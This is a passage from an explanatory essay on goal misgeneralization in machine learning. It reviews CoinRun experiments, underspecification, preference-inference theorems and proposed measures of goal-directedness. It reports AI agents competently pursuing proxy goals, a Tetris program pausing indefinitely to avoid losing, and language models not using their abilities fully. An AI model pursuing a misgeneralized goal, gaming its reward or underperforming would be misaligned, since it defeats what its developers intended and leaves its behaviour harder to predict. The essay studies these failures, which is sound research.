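The word "shortcut" covers much more than that. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing, which is a case of reward misspecification, and to robots that adapt too closely to the details of a simulation and then do badly in the real world, which is often a capability failure. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) find traces of shortcut learning in failures across domains, vulnerability to adversarial attacks and bias towards majority groups, and propose looking for a single solution. Such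 a broad term helps in the search for common causes, but it doesn't distinguish systems that stayed competent after the shift from those that didn't.

The same year, D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Developers usually treat these predictors as interchangeable, but they can behave very differently when the distribution shifts.

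One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. At the start, each infected person passes the disease to β others per day and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Infections then grow at a rate of about β − 1/*D*, so early case numbers determine only that difference. If β = 0.3 and *D* = 10, the growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day. If β = 0.7 and *D* = 2, it is 0.7 − 0.5, which is also 0.2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of a population without immunity would be infected at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second.

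Which of several equally good predictors a neural network learns can depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the network's starting values. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their seeds. The copies classified 75.9% of the held-out photographs correctly, give or take 0.11 percentage points. The researchers found that arbitrary choices like the seed affected how well systems did on tests for particular weaknesses across the applications they studied, including vision, medical imaging, language and health records.

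Goal misgeneralization fits this description because the reward in CoinRun was consistent with two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* likewise attributes the problem to underspecified rather than incorrect feedback.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguished underspecification from what they called structural failures, in which the training data favor the wrong rule. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous, and their judgment may rest on information that isn't in the photograph. A classifier then has to use the ink to score highest in training, even though the labels may be correct. The case therefore falls somewhere between goal misgeneralization and reward misspecification. Two classifiers trained in the same way should both learn to use the ink, whereas in an underspecified case they may learn different rules.

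Underspecification doesn't require a competent wrong rule, either. The epidemic model with the wrong β and *D* makes a bad forecast. In a more realistic example, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye from genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together, so one variant can stand for a group, and each predictor used a different selection of variants to represent the same groups. All of them did about equally well on people from the mainly British population used for training. On people the researchers classed as "non-British", their performance varied much more, and the rank correlation between performance on the two populations was only 0.135. Some variants had presumably served as proxies for others that affect eye pressure. When those proxies weakened, the predictions got worse, with no sign that the predictors were doing some other task well.

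### A wrong rule or a missing skill?

*Goal Misgeneralization* explicitly includes classifiers. Its definition covers any learned function from inputs to outputs, whether the outputs are labels or actions. An appendix reinterprets several errors in image classification as wrong goals. In one study, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies and deliberately chose wolf pictures that all had snow in them. The classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow and "husky" otherwise. The appendix describes the classifier's goal as detecting snow.

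Two medical examples in the appendix are less clear. A classifier for skin lesions was more likely to answer "malignant" when a ruler was visible, and a classifier for chest X-rays was more likely to predict pneumonia for images from hospitals with sicker patients. These tendencies show that a proxy influenced the answers, but not that either classifier would be good at detecting rulers or hospitals.

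Even the snow classifier may not fit the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*, which requires a system to remain capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. A system counts as capable if developers could tune it to achieve that goal quickly relative to training it from scratch. The appendix does not apply this test to the snow classifier, and lists its capability only as "image feature detection", a much more general skill than telling a wolf from a husky. If the classifier never learned what wolves look like, it lacks the skill that the intended goal requires.

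Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category but shape mostly survived. An ordinary ResNet-50 had the right label among its five likeliest answers for only 16.4% of the redrawn pictures. Chance would give 0.5% with 1,000 categories, so the network could use what remained to some extent, but not much. A ResNet-50 trained on the redrawn pictures reached 79.0%. On images that combined one category's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin, it chose by shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the ordinary network.

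This shows that the network's design did not prevent it from learning to use shape. But the new network went through the redrawn pictures 60 times, which is a full course of training, so the original network was probably good at texture and poor at shape. It still applied the rule it had learned competently, but it lacked a skill that the intended goal required.

The CoinRun agent differs from a classifier because most of its skills serve either goal. It needs to jump and dodge whether it is heading for the coin or the end of the level. For a classifier, recognizing the cue is most of the task. A network that has learned to recognize elephant skin may have learned very little about the shape of an elephant. Learning the wrong cue can therefore be the same event as failing to learn the right one, which is the best argument that wrong goals and missing skills are hard to separate in supervised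 learning.

### Bugs or features

Adversarial examples are even harder to categorize. Someone changes an image slightly, often too slightly for people to see, and the classifier mislabels it. In the early version of their paper, Koch and colleagues called these examples a well-known kind of capability failure. This seems natural at first, since the classifier recognizes the object in the original image but not in the altered one.

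In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that the small changes in adversarial examples affect patterns that people don't notice but that do help predict the label. In one experiment, they altered images so that a network mistook them for another category, relabeled them with that category, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network still classified unaltered images much better than chance, so it must have learned useful patterns that people had not noticed. Geirhos and colleagues drew on this work when they suggested that adversarial examples are at least partly a result of shortcut learning.

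If they are right, a classifier fooled by an adversarial example may be competently applying its usual rule. The attacker has changed the cue that the rule depends on, just as the researchers changed the cat's skin.

Other weaknesses look more like bugs. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed a simplified neural network in which the first layer of weights is random and only the second is learned. They designed a small shift in the inputs to hurt one such model. The shift could roughly triple that model's error, while hardly affecting other models with the same error on the original distribution. The weakness therefore came from the one model's random weights, not from a pattern in the data that any good classifier would use. The analysis assumes a very simple task and networks of unlimited size, so it is not direct evidence about image classifiers, but it shows that an attacker can exploit accidents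 of a model's random weights as well as its useful features.

The intended goal is also unclear in these cases. Designers may only want correct labels on ordinary photographs, in which case a pattern people can't see is as good a cue as any other. Or they may want the classifier to use the features that people use, but labeling a picture "cat" doesn't specify which of its features the classifier should use.

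For the cat with elephant skin, the researchers could state the competing rules beforehand and check which one the answers followed. With adversarial examples, researchers usually have to study the network itself to find the change that will fool it, and they often can't describe the relevant pattern in terms a person would recognize. This makes it harder to say whether the network has applied a rule or merely broken down. Koch and colleagues' label of "capability failure" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, and the published paper's more cautious wording is better.

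### Rules and plans

Geirhos and colleagues tell a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats turned out to be smelling the paint. Adapting a principle from animal psychology, they recommend that researchers not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains its results equally well. This principle is a reason to be careful with the word "goal" as well as words such as "understanding". The rule "elephant skin means elephant" predicts a texture classifier's answers, and saying that the classifier is pursuing texture adds nothing.

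The rats presumably wanted the reward and used the smell of the paint as a means of getting it. An experimenter could have blocked a passage and watched whether they found another way round. A classifier can't be tested this way, because it produces one label and the task ends. In the usual tests, its answer doesn't affect the next picture, and it can't get around an obstacle by trying something else.

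Attributing a goal to the CoinRun agent explains more than attributing one to a classifier. If the agent's goal is to reach the end of the level, we can predict that it will jump over crates, avoid monsters, and keep going after it has passed the coin. Its actions vary with the circumstances but lead to the same outcome. The agent's policy is also just a function, from observations to actions, so the mathematics alone doesn't distinguish it from a classifier. But its actions affect what it observes next, so over many steps an observer can see whether it corrects its course towards a particular result.

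By 2018, researchers had used a second set of labels to distinguish classifiers that reliably follow a wrong rule from those that make random errors. But classification can't show whether a system will choose different means to reach the same wrong end. Researchers who studied only classifiers could have discovered the texture rule, but they couldn't have discovered an agent that finds its way past every obstacle to the wrong place.

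## How can a competent failure be measured?

Mikulik conceded in *2-D Robustness* that his two axes lacked the clear metrics available for robustness on a single scale. If this is why researchers concentrated on capability failures, competent failures should be hard to measure even for people who try.

A reader of Mikulik's note suggested measuring a system's competence by how many training steps a new system needs to match it. Researchers would watch the original system in the new setting, infer its reward function by inverse reinforcement learning, and train a new system until it did equally well on that function. The new system could match an agent stuck against a wall almost at once, but would need much longer to match skilful behaviour. The method's weakness is that inferring a reward function requires assuming something about how competent the original system is.

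### One behaviour, many goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed how much depends on that assumption. They presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, a year before Mikulik's note. The paper is mainly about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but its argument applies to other agents too.

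They describe an agent as having two parts. The reward function *R* assigns a value between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy π. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner (a function that maps reward functions to policies) makes the two compatible. One such planner produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even if an observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

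For example, suppose an agent stands in the middle of a short corridor with a coin at one end. It can move left or right, and it always moves right, wherever the coin is. All of these pairs produce that policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What the agent is like |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the action with the highest reward | 1 for moving right, 0 for moving left | Skilled, with the wrong goal |
| Chooses the action with the lowest reward | −1 for moving right, 0 for moving left | Skilled at doing the opposite of what it wants |
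| Moves right whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Has no goal |
| Moves right whatever the reward | 1 for moving towards the coin, 0 for moving away | Has the intended goal but no skill |

Armstrong and Mindermann constructed the pairs in the top three rows for policies in general and called them degenerate. In each, the planner or the reward function restates the policy. Under the pair in the bottom row, which is an instance of their theorem, the same behaviour counts as a capability failure. Watching the agent in more corridors would not help, because the same constructions work for whatever it does there.

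Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Applying the planner in a compatible pair to the reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few short instructions can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so those pairs are among the simplest. Simplicity can't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so an agent that skilfully seeks coins is about as simple as one that hates coins and plans to minimise its own reward.

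These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any chosen pair the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify biases in detail. For example, in one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

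In the comments under *2-D Robustness*, the reader who defended the two axes argued that Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows only that splitting a policy into a planner and a reward function needs additional assumptions. They would probably agree. They pointed out that people often reach similar judgments about each other's wishes and mistakes, and concluded that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity.

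The designers of the corridor agent would know much more about it than its policy. They would know that they had rewarded it for reaching coins and that every coin in training lay to the right, so a hatred of coins would be an unlikely explanation. They could also give it a little practice with coins on the left. If it learned to turn round within a few attempts, it presumably already had the skills to see the coin and move left. With a language model, designers could change the prompt instead. Such evidence isn't conclusive, because practice can teach a missing skill as well as reveal an existing one. But it makes the theorem less of an obstacle for trained systems than for people, who can't be retrained to see which explanation was right.

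### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues wrote their assumptions into a formal definition that uses a 2018 framework by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. The framework distinguishes "agents", which choose actions to reach a goal, from "devices", which react to what they observe by a fixed rule. The evidence is a trajectory τ, a record of the situations a system encountered and what it did in each.

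To apply the test, researchers first list the possible goals and give each one a prior probability η(*R*), which is how plausible they consider it before seeing the behaviour. For each goal, they calculate how likely an agent with that goal would be to produce the trajectory. They then add up the results, weighted by the priors, to get the agent mixture:

*P*(τ | agent) = Σ *P*(τ | agent with goal *R*) · η(*R*)

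They do the same for a list of fixed rules *d* to get the device mixture:

*P*(τ | device) = Σ *P*(τ | device *d*) · η(*d*)

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the shifted environment and its trajectories there satisfy, on average,

*P*(τ | agent) > *P*(τ | device)

The calculation also gives the likely goals, because each goal's probability given the trajectory is proportional to its term in the agent mixture.

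The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. Every accessible square was equally likely in advance to be the goal. They allowed for agents that sometimes act at random. Their devices could detect only what kind of square, such as a wall or the goal, lay in the direction of the last move.

They wrote the trajectories by hand instead of training a network. In the familiar case, the system takes the shortest path to a goal in its usual place. In the goal misgeneralization case, the goal has moved, but the system still takes the shortest path to the usual place. A robust system goes to the goal wherever it is. In the capability failure case, the system starts from an unfamiliar square and moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to reach the one route it has memorized.

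| Trajectory | Agent mixture (−log) | Device mixture (−log) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the two middle columns means a better prediction. For goal misgeneralization, the agent mixture's number is lower by 15.9. If the numbers are natural logarithms, the trajectory is about eight million times as likely under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. For the capability failure, the device mixture predicts slightly better.

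The test also classifies the successful trajectories as the work of agents, so it has to be combined with the reward to identify competent failures. An agent with high reward has succeeded, an agent with low reward has pursued a different goal, and a device with low reward has lost its skill. This makes Mikulik's two axes measurable, at least on a small grid. But the researchers designed each trajectory as a clear example of its type, so the results don't show how well the test would classify the messier behaviour of a trained network.

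### Could the system quickly learn the intended task?

The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* doesn't need prior probabilities. It counts a system as capable of a task if developers could quickly tune it to do that task, for example by rewriting a prompt or training it further on a small amount of data. This is the test that the snow classifier might have failed. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without any tuning.

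A system shows goal misgeneralization in a new setting if it is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits a different goal. For their own examples, Shah and colleagues also required the other goal to be a non-trivial task on which the system achieves close to the best possible score. This excludes trivial cases, such as an agent that stands still and is counted as pursuing the goal of standing still.

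Unlike the tuning definition, Langosco and colleagues' agents-and-devices definition does not require the system to be capable of the intended task. Suppose an agent that has never learned to turn left runs efficiently to the right-hand end of a level and misses a coin behind it. Under the agents-and-devices definition, this is goal misgeneralization, because the agent's reward is low and the goal "reach the right-hand end" predicts its route well. Under the tuning definition, it is a capability failure if the agent would need about as much training to learn to turn left as a new agent would.

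Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional. It sets no threshold for how quick the tuning must be, so two researchers could run the same experiment and classify the system differently. It also requires an experiment beyond watching the system fail. Langosco and colleagues trained a new series of agents on levels with moved coins instead of retraining the original agent, so their results don't show how quickly that agent could have learned to go for the coin.

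Goals can also be partly wrong. In another experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point each time a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, each of which destroys one monster. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and another on 200-step episodes, then ran both for 200 steps. The agent trained on short episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than the other, even after most of the monsters were gone. But it still collected some apples, so its goal lay somewhere between the intended one and "always prefer shields".

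The agent trained on long episodes served as a baseline. Once the monsters were gone, it picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. The researchers used a similar scale for the agent that drove its trees extinct, measuring its "affinity" for trees from 0 (roughly random movement) to 1 (chopping as greedily as possible). When its reward first peaked, the agent still had a noticeable affinity for trees even when only one to three were left. Researchers can use scales like these to measure how far a goal has gone wrong, but they have to design a new one for each environment.

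### Counting failures in games

In their main experiments, Langosco and colleagues used much simpler measures than either definition. They adapted games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically, and usually trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" trained a series of agents in CoinRun, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. If an agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, the paper counted the episode as a capability failure. If the agent missed the coin and reached the end, the paper counted it as goal misgeneralization. An agent that ignores coins will still run into some by accident, so the paper also calculated how often a policy would miss the coin if the coin were invisible to it.

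Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin at a lower rate than the one calculated for an invisible coin, so they may not have ignored it completely.

The researchers counted goal misgeneralization on levels with the coin in a random place, but they counted capability failures on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end. The second count therefore measures how reliable the agents were in familiar conditions, and it can't show whether moving the coin also made them die or get stuck more often. A full comparison would sort every episode on the shifted levels into success, capability failure or goal misgeneralization.

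The researchers also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because by then the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was.

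Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between shape and colour. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. An agent choosing at random would have chosen the gem about half the time.

The agent clearly preferred colour, but whether that is a failure depends on what the designers wanted. In training, they rewarded it for reaching a yellow line, so the reward did not distinguish between colour and shape. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. Their measurement is therefore stronger evidence of what the agent pursued than of whether that goal was wrong.

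In the fourth game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it had already collected.

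How much this detour lowers the agent's score depends on whether researchers discount later rewards. Training discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a delay of 100 steps reduces a chest's value to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, of what it would have been. Without discounting, an agent that eventually opens every chest gets a perfect score. Langosco and colleagues found that reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but some of the difference may come from the number of chests an agent could open in each kind of maze. They described the agent's habits but did not give a rate of goal misgeneralization for this game.

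### An agent whose parts disagree

The CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted at least two goals, moving right and reaching the wall at the end of the level. To distinguish between them, the researchers examined the agent's two parts, the critic and the actor. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. The actor chooses actions, and in training it learns to favour those that the critic's estimates support.

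The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they calculated which parts of the image affected the estimate most, the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

They then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. An actor that shared the critic's preference for the wall would have stopped there or come back to it. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent went through.

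The critic therefore suggests that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, while its behaviour suggests that the goal was to move right. The actor had learned an unreliable proxy for the critic's estimates, which were based on an unreliable proxy for the coin. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the right values.

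None of these experiments needed a general solution to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The researchers guessed which proxy an agent might have learned, built levels where the proxy and the intended goal required different actions, and recorded which one the agent pursued. Geirhos and colleagues had done much the same with texture and shape in 2018. Difficulty of measurement therefore does little to explain why nobody ran such experiments earlier. It better explains the lack of a standard measure, since researchers can calculate accuracy for any labeled dataset, but each new proxy needs its own test and scoring method.

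### Objections to the measurements

Counting works only for goals someone has thought of. The permeable wall ruled out "stop at the wall" as the actor's goal, but "get as far as possible from the start" would fit its behaviour as well as "move right". Langosco and colleagues accept this and claim only that a plausible proxy exists. That is enough to show that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin, but not to predict what it would do in a level that ran from right to left.

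The agents-and-devices test compares many goals at once, but its result depends on the priors. Langosco and colleagues admit that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. The choice of prior hardly matters on their grid, because the agent mixture was favored by a factor of about eight million. A different prior would change the result only if it made the goal's old position millions of times less plausible. But a prior was easy to define on the grid because every possible goal was a single square. In CoinRun, a goal could involve any combination of walls, coins, enemies, directions and speeds, and there is no obvious list to start from.

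The calculation also becomes impractical in larger environments. Researchers could train an agent with a particular goal and watch how it behaves, but Langosco and colleagues note that this is intractable in practice. At about 30 hours per run, training one agent for each of the 400 squares in a 20-by-20 grid would take up to 12,000 hours, and a realistic environment would have far more possible goals. They also point out that the division into agents and devices doesn't naturally fit systems made up of several agents.

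Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, objected that capability failures and competent pursuit of wrong goals often occur together. Her example was a skin-lesion classifier that relies on rulers in the photographs. It fails on more varied photographs because it has learned the wrong goal. The tuning definition would classify this failure by how quickly the model could learn to judge the lesions themselves, which can't be determined from its errors alone.

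Hadshar also stressed that the evidence is purely behavioural. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on *Goal Misgeneralization*, said in an interview for the review that researchers can't really say a system has learned a goal, and that it may just be following the wrong heuristic. Both working definitions allow for this, but the difference between a goal and a heuristic matters for predicting whether a system will get round a new obstacle.

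### Later measures of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how strongly a system pursues a goal. The measure is based on the idea that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps predict what it does. It compares a prediction of the system's actions that assumes it pursues a given goal with some degree of competence to one that assumes it acts at random.

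For a single decision, the goal-based prediction gives each action *d* in situation *s* a probability proportional to exp(β · E[*U* | *d*, *s*]), where *U* is the value of the outcome. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes more likely. Researchers choose the β that best predicts the observed behaviour. The score is the average log probability of the actions taken under this prediction, minus the same average under random guessing.

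MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1, missing it is worth −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives the cheese side a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with log ½ ≈ −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

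Because the method fits the level of competence to the behaviour, it can recognize a clumsy pursuit of a goal. It can also be applied to the agent in the corridor. Suppose the coin is always on the right in training and equally likely to be on either side in the test. The following scores are calculated from the definition, not measured:

| Agent and setting | Score for "get the coin" | Score for "reach the right-hand end" |
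|---|---|---|
| Always moves right, training | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always moves right, test | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always moves to the coin, test | 0.69 | 0 |
| Moves at random, test | 0 | 0 |

In training, the goal of getting the coin is indistinguishable from the goal of reaching the right-hand end. In the test, an agent that has lost its skill scores 0 for both goals, while an agent with the wrong goal scores 0 for the coin and the maximum for the right-hand end. Accuracy would be the same for both agents, since neither gets the coin.

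The measure still has Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for the cheese goal, because the score is the same for a goal and its opposite. MacDermott and colleagues note that researchers could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. They also warn that any policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score if the goal can refer to the actions themselves. They avoid this by defining goals over outcomes. That makes little difference in a corridor where each move leads directly to one end, because the outcome reflects the action. Researchers would need a longer route with obstacles to distinguish an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end from one that always moves right.

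MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell towards 0. The score for the environment's own goal also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because success in an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. They also had a neural network search for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour. The score for that goal stayed high as the target area grew, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed towards them.

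The search removes the need to guess the goal, but it can miss the goal that fits best and may be too slow for complex environments. It also requires researchers to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of behaviour are not enough. Most importantly for goal misgeneralization, the score applies only to the distribution on which researchers measure it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from those that merely fit one distribution, but they leave this to later work.

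Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticized earlier measures for mixing goal-directedness with capability. A weak system may try hard and fail, while a strong one may succeed without much effort. They therefore compare a model's performance with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (achievable performance − random performance)

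In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but every measurement contains a random error. The researchers separately test how accurately the model can estimate the height of a single block. They use those errors to simulate the towers it would build if it measured equally carefully in the larger task.

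Suppose a model builds a tower from two of four blocks. Two blocks picked at random would make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two would make one of 17 cm. If the model's measuring skill should allow it to reach 16.8 cm, which is 1.8 cm above chance, but its towers average 16.2 cm, which is 1.2 cm above chance, its score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A score of 1 would mean it used its skill fully, even though its towers would still fall short of 17 cm. A negative score means the model did worse than chance, as the sphere agent did when it followed the anti-expert.

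Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, all since surpassed by newer ones. Most did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to try hard narrowed the gap but did not close it.

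This lets researchers separate how capable a model is from how much it uses that capability, but only for the goal in the prompt. A low score could mean that the model made little effort or that it was competently pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring each block many times. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would also have to measure how well the model pursues those other goals.

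One way to look for competent failures is to examine the network itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines this with behavioural tests. Its framework starts with standard capability tests, then changes the environment in controlled ways and gives the agent tasks with several goals. It also uses probes, which are simple models trained to detect particular information in a network's internal activity. MacDermott and colleagues had suggested that methods that examine a network's internals might identify a system's goals more reliably under distribution shift, but considered them less practical than behavioural tests for the time being.

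## Did benchmarks or weak early systems keep attention on accuracy drops?

If a few simple counts are enough to detect a wrong goal in a game, researchers must have had another reason for recording mostly drops in accuracy. One explanation is that machine-learning researchers compete on benchmarks, which are shared tests with an agreed score, and the usual scores for distribution shift don't depend on what goal a system pursues. Another explanation is that early agents had too little skill to pursue any goal in an unfamiliar setting, so researchers rarely saw one competently pursue the wrong goal.

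### What the scores leave out

The simplest way to measure the effect of distribution shift is to calculate the drop in accuracy, which is a system's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution minus its accuracy on the shifted data.

Corruption error measures how often a classifier mislabels images degraded by effects such as noise, blur or artificial fog. Researchers usually average the error rate over several levels of severity and divide it by a reference network's error rate, so that easy and hard kinds of damage count about equally. If a network mislabels 40% of foggy images and the reference network mislabels 80%, the first network's corruption error for fog is 50%.

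To measure worst-group accuracy, researchers sort the test images into groups, for example by object and background. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst, so it is low if the classifier gets nearly every image in one group wrong, even when its average accuracy is high.

Suppose two classifiers learn to tell seabirds from woodland birds using daylight photographs in which every seabird is over water and every woodland bird is among trees. Both classify all the held-out daylight photographs correctly. The test photographs were taken at dusk and show equal numbers of each kind of bird against each background. One classifier learned to go by the background and still does. The other can't detect anything in the poor light and answers "seabird" every time.

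| Accuracy at dusk | Labels by background | Always answers "seabird" |
|---|---|---|
| Seabirds over water | 100% | 100% |
| Seabirds among trees | 0% | 100% |
| Woodland birds over water | 0% | 0% |
| Woodland birds among trees | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Drop from daylight accuracy | 50 points | 50 points |
| Worst group | 0% | 0% |

The two classifiers have the same accuracy drop and worst-group accuracy, even though the first still recognizes backgrounds well and the second has lost its skill. Their corruption errors would match too if researchers treated dusk as a type of image corruption, because that score also comes from the error rate.

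Researchers can tell the classifiers apart by their accuracy on each of the four groups. A benchmark with groups therefore comes close to testing for wrong rules, if researchers report every group and choose the groups by the right proxy. Sorting the pictures by background might not reveal a classifier that had learned to rely on the photographer's watermark.

A wrong goal can also look like mild unreliability. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, disputed the common view that neural networks work well within their limits and break outside them, arguing that their performance declines gradually as inputs move further from the training distribution. But an average can fall gradually even when each failure is complete. Suppose an agent solves 98% of CoinRun levels when the coin is at the end, but always misses the coin when it is elsewhere. Moving the coin in 10% of the levels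 would lower the agent's success rate to about 88%, and moving it in half of them would lower it to 49%. The rate would fall smoothly as the coin was moved in more levels, although the agent had the same wrong goal throughout.

These accuracy scores also count every error the same, no matter how much harm it does. Lohn describes a safety standard for cars under which engineers rate a possible fault by how severe the injuries would be, how likely the situation is, and how easily a driver could control it, so two equally likely faults can get different ratings.

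### What researchers compete on

Several studies have looked at how much scores like these matter to researchers. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) analyzed the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, noting every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers and generalization in 89%. Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time, though by a stricter statistic their agreement about the values in each paper was only moderate.

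Birhane and colleagues found that the papers treated generalization as a form of performance, meaning that a model generalizes if it performs well on a range of samples, datasets or tasks. The figure for generalization therefore doesn't establish a strong interest in unfamiliar conditions. Performance meant the average correctness of individual predictions, weighted equally, and the annotators found no discussion of alternatives. Of the 100 papers, 98 never mentioned possible negative effects. Researchers who don't discuss harm have little reason to distinguish a capability failure from competent pursuit of a wrong goal when both get the same score.

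Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets researchers choose. (This is Bernard Koch, not the Jack Koch who worked on the CoinRun experiments.) Their data came from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning research, and covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if papers use one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each, the coefficient is 0.60 with the researchers' small-sample correction.

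By 2020 the median coefficient for a task was 0.60. After adjustment for each task's size and age, the coefficient had risen by an estimated 0.113 since 2015, with a weaker trend in language research. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses recorded across the whole catalogue.

Researchers had plenty of new datasets but used them less than the established ones. For the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for that task. Someone who published a test for wrong goals in those years might therefore have seen few others use it. Bernard Koch and colleagues also point out good reasons for concentrating on established datasets. A shared benchmark lets a field agree on what counts as progress, and large datasets are expensive to make.

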